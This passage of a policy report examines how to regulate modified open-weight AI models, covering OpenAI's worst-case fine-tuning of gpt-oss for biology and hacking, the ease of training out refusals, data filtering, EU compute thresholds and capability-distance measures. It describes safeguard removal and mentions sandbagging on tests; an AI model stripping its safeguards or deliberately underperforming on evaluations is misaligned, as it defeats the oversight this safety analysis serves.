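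This weakens the comparison with o3. If o3 was below High and the tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, then the tuned gpt-oss was below High too. But METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a judgement about o3 could depend on that single test. The outside reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI reasonably refused, since dropping it would have left a large gap.

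OpenAI reduced its dependence on ProtocolQA by building TroubleshootingBench. Twelve experts with PhDs provided a human baseline on 52 procedures that cannot be found online. Both o3 and the tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert threshold. That makes the result more convincing, though an outsider still can't tell how close either model came to High.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods, and the three made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. METR counts eight of its own 17 recommendations as carried out and one as partly addressed. OpenAI's changes seem to have been useful. They included more training data on laboratory procedures and a corrected version of ProtocolQA to replace one that had overstated the models' scores.

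However, METR reviewed the experiment's design and did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI says the experiment was resource-intensive, and cites it as a case where reviewing the method made sense. The material METR first received included results for another model, o4-mini. METR could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days, and its remit did not cover the merits of releasing the weights. It signed a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed one reference at OpenAI's request but changed none of its conclusions.

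*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also passed academic review at the machine-learning conference ICLR, which accepted it for 2026. But those reviewers could not download the tuned models and check the scores either.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

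OpenAI also gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. It compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these already came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, with or without the extra training.

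The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not train the other models in dangerous capabilities and mostly ran them without a browser. That makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. But the finding also depended on when OpenAI published. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with R1-0528, and Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out during the tests. According to the model card, these two newer models were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the state of the art. Had OpenAI published a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have appeared to advance it further.

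Judging each release by its marginal risk also lets total risk grow in small steps. Suppose the best open model solves 40 hacking exercises, and a freely downloadable model that solves 70 would seriously harm society. If each new release solves four more than the last, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the eighth release solves 72. Only an absolute threshold would stop that release. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

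### What a worst-case test leaves out

A worst-case test covers the worst that one team could produce with the methods and money it had at the time. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data were small and patchy, covering code-breaking puzzles well but including no previously unknown weaknesses in real software. Their attack software was also fairly basic, and they did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed before training.

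Restoring such texts means continuing pre-training, which a company could do but a hobbyist couldn't. Cursor did this with code when it made Composer 2. OpenAI studied only the later stages of training, which may partly explain why it found a small gain in hacking ability.

METR raises a related case that the review excluded. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse without needing the start-up's budget. Birch, which a security training firm made, is the same sort of model. OpenAI assumed an attacker working alone from the original weights, but real derivatives often build on other derivatives.

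A harder problem is that worst-case tests go out of date as training methods improve, and developers can't withdraw published weights. If someone had run such a test on Qwen2.5 before reasoning models appeared, they would probably not have tried training it on 1,000 long worked solutions, the recipe that sharply raised its maths score in the s1 experiment. A developer can repeat the test every year and restrict a closed model further if the result is bad, but it can do little about an open model except warn people.

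### Protections that survive modification

The tests would matter less if developers could build in protections that modifiers can't easily remove. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse a model's refusals, and the refusal rate was near zero after OpenAI retrained its model.

A more promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Anyone modifying the model then has to teach it the dangerous knowledge as well as train it not to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, concludes that filtering pre-training data "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models.

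OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but was trained on the full biology datasets. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have removed little ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject from half the data on it.

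The team adds that an attacker might gain little by putting the filtered data back, which makes sense if the data made so little difference. But the team also says that extra pre-training on the filtered documents might raise the model's scores, and it tested neither idea.

Filtering is also weaker when a model can search the web, because an attacker can let the model look up what it never learned. OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests. Filtering should therefore protect better against misuse of knowledge that is hard to find online.

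Even excluding all harmful data from training may not have a lasting effect. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests of models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such family, Evo, had left out the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test a filter before treating it as permanent.

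When filtering works, it shifts some responsibility to the modifier. Someone who removes the refusals from a model that has dangerous knowledge adds no knowledge, because the original provider already released it with the model. But if the model lacks that knowledge, a modifier who adds it increases the model's capability, and a trigger based on capability gain would detect the increase.

### What the EU expects a provider to foresee

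The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that it is voluntary. Signatories accept that, when they assess and reduce systemic risks, they should consider the model and, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system around it, other software that may include it, and the computing resources available when people use it.

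That principle lists things outside the weights, but the same reasoning seems to apply to changes to the weights themselves. If a provider should foresee that someone will connect its model to a web browser, it should also foresee that someone will fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. People have published such versions of many open models. A risk assessment of an open-weight model that ignored them would leave out versions that attackers could use instead of the original.

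The Commission's guidelines put the limit of a provider's foresight at modifications that use a third of the original training compute. The attacker OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss test could exceed that limit. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a third is 700,000 hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that much time costs $1.4 million, which is within the attacker's seven-figure budget. With $5 million, the attacker could buy more computing time than the whole original run used. Lack of expertise and data, more than lack of chips, would then stop the attacker from building a rival to gpt-oss. OpenAI's own experiments didn't necessarily use that much compute, but OpenAI thought it worthwhile to estimate the effect of modifications that might exceed the limit.

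By the Commission's reasoning, a systemic-risk provider's own assessment should already cover changes below the one-third threshold. OpenAI has shown that a large laboratory can cover the removal of refusals and several known kinds of extra training in its own assessment, but not that a provider can foresee every small modification. The s1 run was tiny, and its result was hard to foresee because the recipe was new.

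A better rule would divide responsibility by what a competent worst-case test would have found. Suppose the company behind Alder had trained its own hacking version, which solved 68 exercises. Birch, which solves 70, would then be about what the company expected when it published Alder, and the company should answer for that choice. If the company's best effort had solved only 45, Birch's maker would have added new capability and should carry more of the duty. This approach would need a standard for competent testing, because otherwise a provider could limit its responsibility by testing badly.

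None of this would have obliged OpenAI to test gpt-oss. At peak speed, 2.1 million H100-hours amount to at most 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model therefore fell outside the code's safety chapter, unless other compute that counts towards the total took it past the threshold or the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. As an ordinary open model, it probably also qualified for the open-source exemption from some documentation duties. OpenAI ran the most relevant test for derivatives under its own policy.

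### Open models in 2026

OpenAI's result came from a model well behind the best closed ones. The result's value as a precedent depends on how long open models stay behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's combined index of capabilities was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

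In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open model, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in 2025 had been six to ten months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

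A newer estimate, from 16 October, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. The methods differ, so this does not prove that the gap has widened again. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that public tests understate the general gap by almost half compared with private ones. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make those models look worse than they are.

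AISI's figures are a poor substitute for a worst-case test because the institute didn't try to get the most out of the open models. It thinks its results slightly underestimate their ability. OpenAI's hacking training improved gpt-oss only a little, so "slightly" is plausible for a modest effort to improve a model, but not for one on Cursor's scale. Much the same limitation applies to AISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it ran with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder reports that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. K3 also helped with offensive work without objecting, so an attacker would not have needed to remove its refusals first.

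Published tests of this kind show what a leading open model does on the day it comes out. To learn what others could turn it into, a developer has to build and test the most dangerous version itself, as OpenAI did, and the results are likely to become more worrying. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trailed in biology by the six to ten months that AISI measured in hacking that year, they would have reached a similar level between January and May 2026. The lag in biology may be quite different, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer whose model reached High in the same test would have to keep the weights private or publish a model that it knew others could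 make dangerous.

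## Measuring how far a modified model has changed

A developer's worst-case test shows what others could turn a model into, but it doesn't settle whether a particular derivative differs enough from its base to count as a new model. The EU's general test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and the only measure the European Commission offers for this is compute. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues look for ways to measure the change itself. A regulator could test both models and compare the results, which takes time and money. Or it could estimate the change from facts about the modification, such as its cost or the amount of data used, which costs less but requires experiments to check that the estimates are accurate.

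The study is advice from outside experts and does not state the Commission's position. It cites the July 2025 guidelines, so the Commission had already settled on the one-third criterion when the study came out. Its main example is a provider that develops a new version of its own model, which the guidelines treat as the same model however much it changes. But Pacchiardi and colleagues think the assessment should not depend on how the model was changed, so their measures also work for downstream modifiers.

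### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores, one for each broad ability. The method comes from *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same four researchers, who wanted to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. They started from 14 abilities that earlier researchers had derived partly from a theory of human intelligence, and kept four:

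- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a mass of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They recommend scoring models with ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability each question demands. To find a model's reasoning score, testers sort the questions by how much reasoning they demand, leave out any that demand more of some other ability, and find the level at which the model answers half correctly. A model that answers 90% correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5 scores 4.

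On this scale, GPT-4o averages 3.90 across the four abilities. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1 average 4.44 and 5.33, and the 32-billion-weight student of R1 averages 4.40. The scale is more practical than percentages because testers can add harder questions and keep using the same levels, whereas a model that already gets 95% on a test has little room to raise its score.

Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human ability, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. To check level 5 directly, they would need around 100,000 test-takers to expect one correct answer, so they suggest extrapolating from results at lower levels. The scores of the strongest models, which matter most for safety, would therefore have the weakest link to human ability.

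They think a score of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, though they don't set a threshold. They name GPT-4o as a model that would qualify, but it narrowly misses 4.0 by the averages in their own table, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 passes with 4.13. A regulator who adopted any such threshold would face many disputes over differences of a tenth of a point.

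### The distance between two profiles

Once testers have a profile for the base model and one for the derivative, they can turn the difference into a single number. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in the separate scores and ignores whether each change is a gain or a loss:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

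An alternative, the L∞ distance, is the largest single change. The table compares the two distances for an invented example, a base model with the profile (3, 3, 4, 2) and three derivatives.

| Derivative | Profile | L1 distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gain | (3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 2.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Narrow gain | (3, 3, 4, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Broad loss | (2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

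A distance of 2 is a substantial change. GPT-4o and o1-mini differ by an average of 0.54 per ability, so the distance between them is at least 2.2.

All three derivatives have the same L1 distance from the original. The largest single change is greater for the model with the narrow gain, but it is the same for the model that improved at everything and the model that got worse at everything. A regulator worried about danger would want to tell those two apart, since a quantised copy that has lost half a level in each ability hardly needs a new risk assessment. The easiest remedy is to count only gains, which gives 2 for each of the improved models and 0 for the weakened one. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose this, although they observe that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. They were asking when a model becomes a different one, which can also happen when it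 gets worse.

They chose the L1 distance mainly because it adds up over a series of changes. Suppose one company raises a model's first score by 1, and a second company takes the result and raises the second score by 1. Each has moved the model a distance of 1, and the final model is at a distance of 2 from the original. If distance were instead the largest change in any single score, the final model would be at a distance of only 1, and the second company's change would add nothing to the total. The L1 distance would suit the chains of modifiers that defeat the one-third rule, because a regulator could measure the last model directly against the first. The distances only add up if later changes don't undo earlier ones. If one company raised a score by 1 and another lowered it by 1, their changes would total 2, but the final model would be at a distance of 0 from the original.

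### Comparing answers one by one

Two models have identical profiles if they get the same share of questions right at every level, even if they answer individual questions differently. The study therefore offers a second direct measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which compares the models' answers to each question in a multiple-choice test. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA to study how often models make the same mistakes.

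Simply counting matching answers would mislead, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a base model and its derivative each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They give the same answer to 90 questions, 75 correctly and 15 incorrectly. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time.

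chance agreement = 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653

CAPA = (0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a derivative as a distinct model if its score against the base falls below a set threshold.

CAPA scores gains and losses in accuracy differently. Suppose fine-tuning corrects 15 of the base model's 20 wrong answers and changes nothing else. The two models then agree on 85 questions, and CAPA is about 0.37. If fine-tuning instead makes 15 of the 80 right answers wrong, the models still agree on 85 questions, but CAPA is about 0.67. Accurate models are expected to agree often, so each disagreement between them lowers the score more. With a threshold of 0.5, the improved model would count as new and the damaged one would not, which is convenient for a regulator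 but unintended.

The full form of CAPA, which uses the probability that each model gives to every option, is hard to use for comparing a model with its derivative, because even an exact copy can score 0. It defines observed agreement as the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If a model always gives the right option 80% and divides the other 20% evenly among the three wrong ones, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.8² + 3 × 0.067² ≈ 0.653. This equals the agreement expected by chance, so the CAPA score is 0. A simple threshold would therefore count an unaltered copy as a new model.

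A regulator could avoid this by recording only each model's chosen answer, in which case an exact copy scores 1. Goel and colleagues include that method for cases where a developer hides the probabilities, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it predicts later behaviour less well. Alternatively, the regulator could measure how well the base model agrees with itself and judge the derivative against that figure.

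The two direct measures can disagree in either direction. If a derivative answers every easy question as before but improves sharply at one level of difficulty, its profile changes while most of its answers stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks, and because a developer may already have a profile from establishing that its model is general-purpose. CAPA depends much more on the choice of questions, which is a weakness for describing a model as a whole but useful to a regulator looking for changes in one subject.

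### Estimating the change from the modification

Testing both models may be too expensive, so the study also considers proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict how much the model has changed. The candidate proxies are the modification's cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights changed. A regulator could use any of these in absolute terms or relative to the base model, as the Commission does with compute.

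No single proxy suits every method. In the study's table, only strength, for instance the number of bits left per weight, applies to quantisation, while cost, compute and data don't. The table has no row for merging, the method for which compute is least informative. Even among fine-tuning methods, the same amount of compute produces different amounts of change, because training a low-rank adapter takes less compute than training every weight.

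Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can link these proxies to changes in behaviour without experiments, and propose a protocol for each method:

1. Choose the metrics that describe the alteration.
2. Design experiments that vary those metrics systematically.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Measure the distance between each altered model's capability profile and the original's.
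5. If the metrics predict that distance well enough, set a threshold for them that corresponds to the threshold for the profile.

Their example is quantisation. A regulator would take several models, store their weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits, score each version on ADeLe and see whether the number of bits predicts how much the score drops.

To see how the fifth step would produce a rule for fine-tuning, consider an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a regulator treats a profile distance of 1 as significant. It trains adapters for five base models and finds an average distance of 0.4 after 10 million tokens of training text and 1.2 after 100 million. If the distance rises by the same amount each time the text doubles, it reaches 1 at about 56 million tokens. The regulator could then ask adapter-makers only how many tokens they trained on, which they already know.

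The protocol can't supply a threshold for a proxy without a threshold for the profile, which the study doesn't set. Step five may also fail for the most important cases. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved a model's maths almost as much as 59,000 did, so the amount of data would have been a poor guide to the improvement. An average over five models is also weak evidence about an unusual recipe, and the cheap modifications that surprise people tend to be unusual.

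The regulator wouldn't have to study every method. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that most derivatives come from a few popular ones, which is plausible, since more than half of the derivatives in Hugging Face's table were adapters. Studying distillation, quantisation and fine-tuning with adapters would cover many derivatives.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are more pessimistic about predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model. Such predictions would let the original provider plan for the changes before release, much as the maker of a high-risk system can. The researchers know of no technique for making them and doubt that anyone will develop one soon, because it is hard to predict how a neural network will respond to new data before training it on that data.

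### What the study leaves open

The study sets no threshold for any of its measures because it treats this as a policy decision, and because a regulator would need to know how many models each possible threshold would cover. That is fair, but without a threshold, a modifier has no more certainty than the words "significant change" already give. The study also leaves open which tools and other software testers should connect to a model.

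It also does not address systemic risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could make a model highly proficient in chemical or biological weapons, or remove its knowledge of them, and that this might change its legal class. They set the question aside to focus on changes in behaviour.

A broad profile can miss a dangerous change. Birch, the invented derivative that solves 70 hacking exercises instead of Alder's 40, might gain only 0.2 in reasoning from its extra training and nothing in the other three abilities. Its distance from Alder would then be 0.2, a tenth of the distance of each derivative in the table above. Hacking depends on planning, which is among the ten abilities that Burden and colleagues left out. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles do not suit a regulator who cares about improvement at a few specific tasks.

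Cedar, whose maker trained out its refusals, would be at a distance of 0 from Alder if the test questions were harmless. The study suggests adding a profile of propensities but leaves this for future work.

CAPA could detect Birch if the testers used questions about hacking. But the standard version works only with multiple-choice questions, and someone can know a lot about hacking without being able to break into anything. Goel and colleagues suggest an extension for tests with open-ended answers but did not try it out.

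For dangerous skills, it would be better to score hacking and biology separately and set a limit for each. The right measure is then the largest single change, because gains in hacking should count even if the model's other skills are unchanged. The L1 distance would still be useful for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a different one. The guidelines use a single phrase for these two purposes, which need different tests.

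A merged model adds the question of which parent to measure from, and the study does not discuss it.

### When companies re-test their own models

Companies that train the most advanced models face a similar problem whenever they update one, and some have had to write a rule for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies on dangerous capabilities. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first was published that September.

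Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies used multiples of effective compute or months of fine-tuning to decide when to test a model again. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses the measure to describe the pace of AI progress, giving the example that tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

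A company that tests again after every fourfold increase in effective compute would reach that point by doubling its compute and making its algorithms twice as efficient. This calculation is much harder for fine-tuning, which may add only a thousandth to the compute but greatly improve the model's abilities. To work out the efficiency gain from a new fine-tuning recipe, the company has to measure how good the resulting model is, so it needs the test result to decide whether to test. Requiring a new test after a set number of months avoids that problem and suits a laboratory that improves a model steadily, but it would be of little use for a downstream modifier who finishes in an afternoon.

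Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) judges later versions of a model by their capabilities. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version again if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind calls such a change a "substantial modification", a phrase that the AI Act uses with a different meaning for high-risk systems.

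To find out whether the first condition holds, Google DeepMind checks versions of the model after each run of post-training, which is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. The check covers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and results on general benchmarks, and may include short versions of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The company does the full assessment only if this check gives a reason for it.

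Google DeepMind also leaves a margin for error by setting an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it could reach that level between two full assessments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) already allowed the company to test more often, or to move the alert, if progress sped up.

Unless the company also ran the short hacking tests, Birch might pass the lightweight check, because general benchmarks would show little change. Cedar would pass the capability check in any case, and Google DeepMind would have to notice the loss of its refusals when it examined the model's safeguards. Because the framework applies to Google's own models, Google DeepMind could assume that the people changing a model want to know whether it has become dangerous, which a regulator can't assume.

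Anthropic's policy, in the version of 8 July 2026, lists capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. One is the ability to give significant help in making biological or chemical weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also says that, across the industry, one safety analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release. The makers of many harmless derivatives could then avoid doing their own analyses, but someone would have to be able to decide which derivatives belong in the category.

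Anthropic has also set a capability trigger based on gain over a fixed baseline. According to its log of updates, it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, and did so for Opus 4.6. Because the baseline is fixed, a series of small improvements will eventually add up to a clear one, which would not happen if Anthropic compared each model only with the one before. Anthropic decides how large a gain counts as clear.

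OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also relies on capability levels. The company's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 suggests that a derivative wouldn't need to be judged from scratch if it is generally no better than a model already judged to be below a level.

The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed a similar approach for systemic-risk models. A company could skip a new safety assessment for a "safely derived" model if the original had been through the whole process and the new one was no more dangerous. The derivative had to score no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The modification also couldn't be intended to raise general capabilities or weaken existing safeguards, and the company had to foresee no new kind of systemic risk. The condition on safeguards would have excluded Cedar, although no capability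 test could have.

When to test a model can also depend on whether the company can withdraw the release, which it can't do once the weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this as a factor, along with planned increases in model size.

### The industry's case for a choice of tests

The EU AI Office's 2025 consultation on its draft guidelines asked whether training compute was the best available measure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* gives Microsoft's answer. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

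Microsoft considered capability tests the best measure in principle. It warned that a compute threshold could cover too many models and miss large gains made with little compute. But it supported the threshold for the time being because compute gives legal certainty, whereas benchmarks saturate, go out of date and lack common standards. It therefore asked for a capability test as an optional alternative.

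The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, disagreed in its response to the consultation, arguing that the rigid compute threshold itself created legal uncertainty and could misidentify the companies that the law covers (BSA, 2025). Both sides have a point, because a company can know its compute in advance but can't be sure that the same threshold will still apply in two years.

The weakness of Microsoft's proposal is that the test is optional. Modifiers above the compute threshold would take it to escape the duties, but those below would have no reason to take a test that could only bring them duties. The option would exempt some large but harmless modifications and leave every small but dangerous one outside the duties, even though Microsoft itself had criticized compute as a measure for overlooking capability gains.

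Microsoft also wanted a looser standard for safely derived models. It thought a derivative should qualify if it did no better than the original in a majority of relevant benchmark categories, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and maths, spatial understanding, long documents, working independently with tools, and advanced software engineering. A derivative could then improve at software engineering and independent work, the two most useful for hacking, as long as it didn't improve in the other four. The ban on modifications that aim to raise capabilities would have remained as a separate safeguard. Microsoft wanted to avoid depending on any single benchmark, but a margin of error or several tests per category would have done that without allowing unlimited improvement in two categories.

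Microsoft asked the AI Office to drop the April draft's rule for modifiers who take a model's total compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. It feared that a small firm could take on all the heavy duties by making a minor change, and that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The July guidelines omit the rule, so Microsoft's argument may have had some effect. The small-firm problem is real, but the AI Office could have addressed it by exempting modifications that don't raise capabilities.

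### What tests catch that compute misses

A strong advantage of capability tests is that the tester doesn't need to know how a model was modified. The same questions would be put to a merge that took less than an hour on ordinary processors, a model produced by a long reinforcement-learning run, and a student trained on another model's answers. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute, decide whether to count a shared pre-training run once or three times, or work out which part of a reinforcement-learning run changed the weights.

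Testers also don't need to know how much compute was used to train the base model. Microsoft warned that modifiers may have no way to find out, because under the draft Code of Practice developers would disclose the figure only to the authorities. Anyone can download both versions of an open-weight model and compare them. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can at least put the same questions to both versions.

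The comparison still depends on how hard the testers try. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them, and says its tests therefore have to be conservative. A modifier has less reason to be careful, because if a ten-point gain brings duties, it benefits from testing the base model well and the derivative badly. The choice of software around the model can account for most of those ten points. Cursor's run of Kimi K2.5 scored almost eight points lower than Moonshot's on the same coding test.

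Burden and colleagues recommend fixing the settings, prompts and available tools in advance, rewording some questions to check that the results hold, and replacing questions that may have leaked into training data. They also want safeguards against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. These rules would help, but a modifier could follow them all and still test its model without the tool that makes it dangerous.

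Using another model as the examiner saves money but adds bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers in a separate multiple-choice test resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-weight Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. A derivative usually resembles its base, so if a modifier uses the base as the examiner in a test for dangerous capabilities, the result will probably overstate the derivative's ability.

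### The cost of testing every derivative

Testing a modified model can take more compute than modifying it. If a reasoning model with 32 billion weights writes 7,000 tokens for each of ADeLe's 16,000 questions, the test takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at two operations per weight for each token. The s1 team's fine-tuning took 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by a similar estimate. The tester also has to run the base model, unless someone has already published its scores. A model that gives short answers would need far less compute.

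Pacchiardi and colleagues call the work "moderately burdensome" but give no figures. That seems right for a company and too mild for a hobbyist, who would also need to get the software and learn how to use it. Tests for dangerous skills cost more. Even with an open model, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46, and one attempt isn't enough to judge a model.

Short tests are unreliable for a large number of models. Suppose a rule applies to any derivative that solves at least ten more of 100 exercises than its base, and both have an even chance on each exercise. A derivative that hasn't improved at all would still appear to gain ten or more about 9% of the time. If modifiers publish 200 derivatives of one model family in a day, the rule would wrongly flag around 18 of them. With 400 exercises and the same ten-point threshold, the error falls to about one in 400,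 or one derivative every two days, but each test costs four times as much. (Real exercises vary in difficulty, so the results would be less random than this, but the direction is the same.)

Compute has none of these problems. A modifier knows roughly how much it used and can be sure, without testing anything, that an afternoon on a laptop is far below a third of the compute used to train the original model. The compute criterion is easy to apply to nearly all derivatives, and it gives the right answer for most of them, which are harmless. It fails mainly for a small number of models whose makers found an efficient way to improve them.

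Capability tests catch modification better than compute does when a competent person runs them, but that advantage doesn't carry over to a rule requiring everyone who modifies a model to test it. A regulator would do better to follow Google DeepMind's sequence, with a quick check for most models and a full test for a few. Either a large amount of compute or heavy use could trigger the full test. Small, little-used derivatives would need some other signal.

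A regulator could use modifiers' own claims as a signal of how far a model has changed. People who improve a model generally want others to know. The s1 team, TNG and Cursor all published benchmark scores for their models, in two cases beside the scores of the base or parent models. A rule could require a fuller test from anyone who advertises a gain above a set size on a listed benchmark. This would cost the regulator very little, but it would give modifiers a reason to keep quiet about their results and would miss anyone who never meant to publish any.

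## Proposals for dividing duties between developer and modifier

Even with a reliable test for modified models, a regulator would have to decide who runs it, who acts on the result and who pays if someone gets hurt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives one reason not to put the whole burden on one side: original developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them, and the firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less skilled.

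Two papers propose detailed ways to divide duties between developer and modifier. One, by Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, came out in March 2025 and appeared in a law journal that August. The other, by law professor Philipp Hacker and operations management professor Matthias Holweg, came out in December 2025.

### Three places to put the duty

Williams and colleagues compare three options. The most direct is to regulate modifiers, who might have to register, document their changes, test the model or add safeguards. An authority could then act directly against a dangerous derivative. But the rules would apply to a large and varied group, and many modifiers might ignore them or give up modifying models. Williams and colleagues also warn that experts are scarce, so if thousands of firms had to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system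 is safe enough for its use, the quality of these arguments might fall.

Another option is to regulate only the original developers. They might have to test what others could do to a model, vet customers, or block fine-tuning above 10% of the original compute unless they make extra checks. They could also leave a safety margin for likely modifications. This approach would keep the number of regulated firms small, but the authority could not act against the modifier. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbid the developer to do. Most of these measures are also impractical once the weights are public.

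The lightest option is voluntary guidance and clearer rules on how tort law, which governs compensation for harm, applies to modifiers. Tort law can address harms that legislators did not foresee, but only after they happen, and victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

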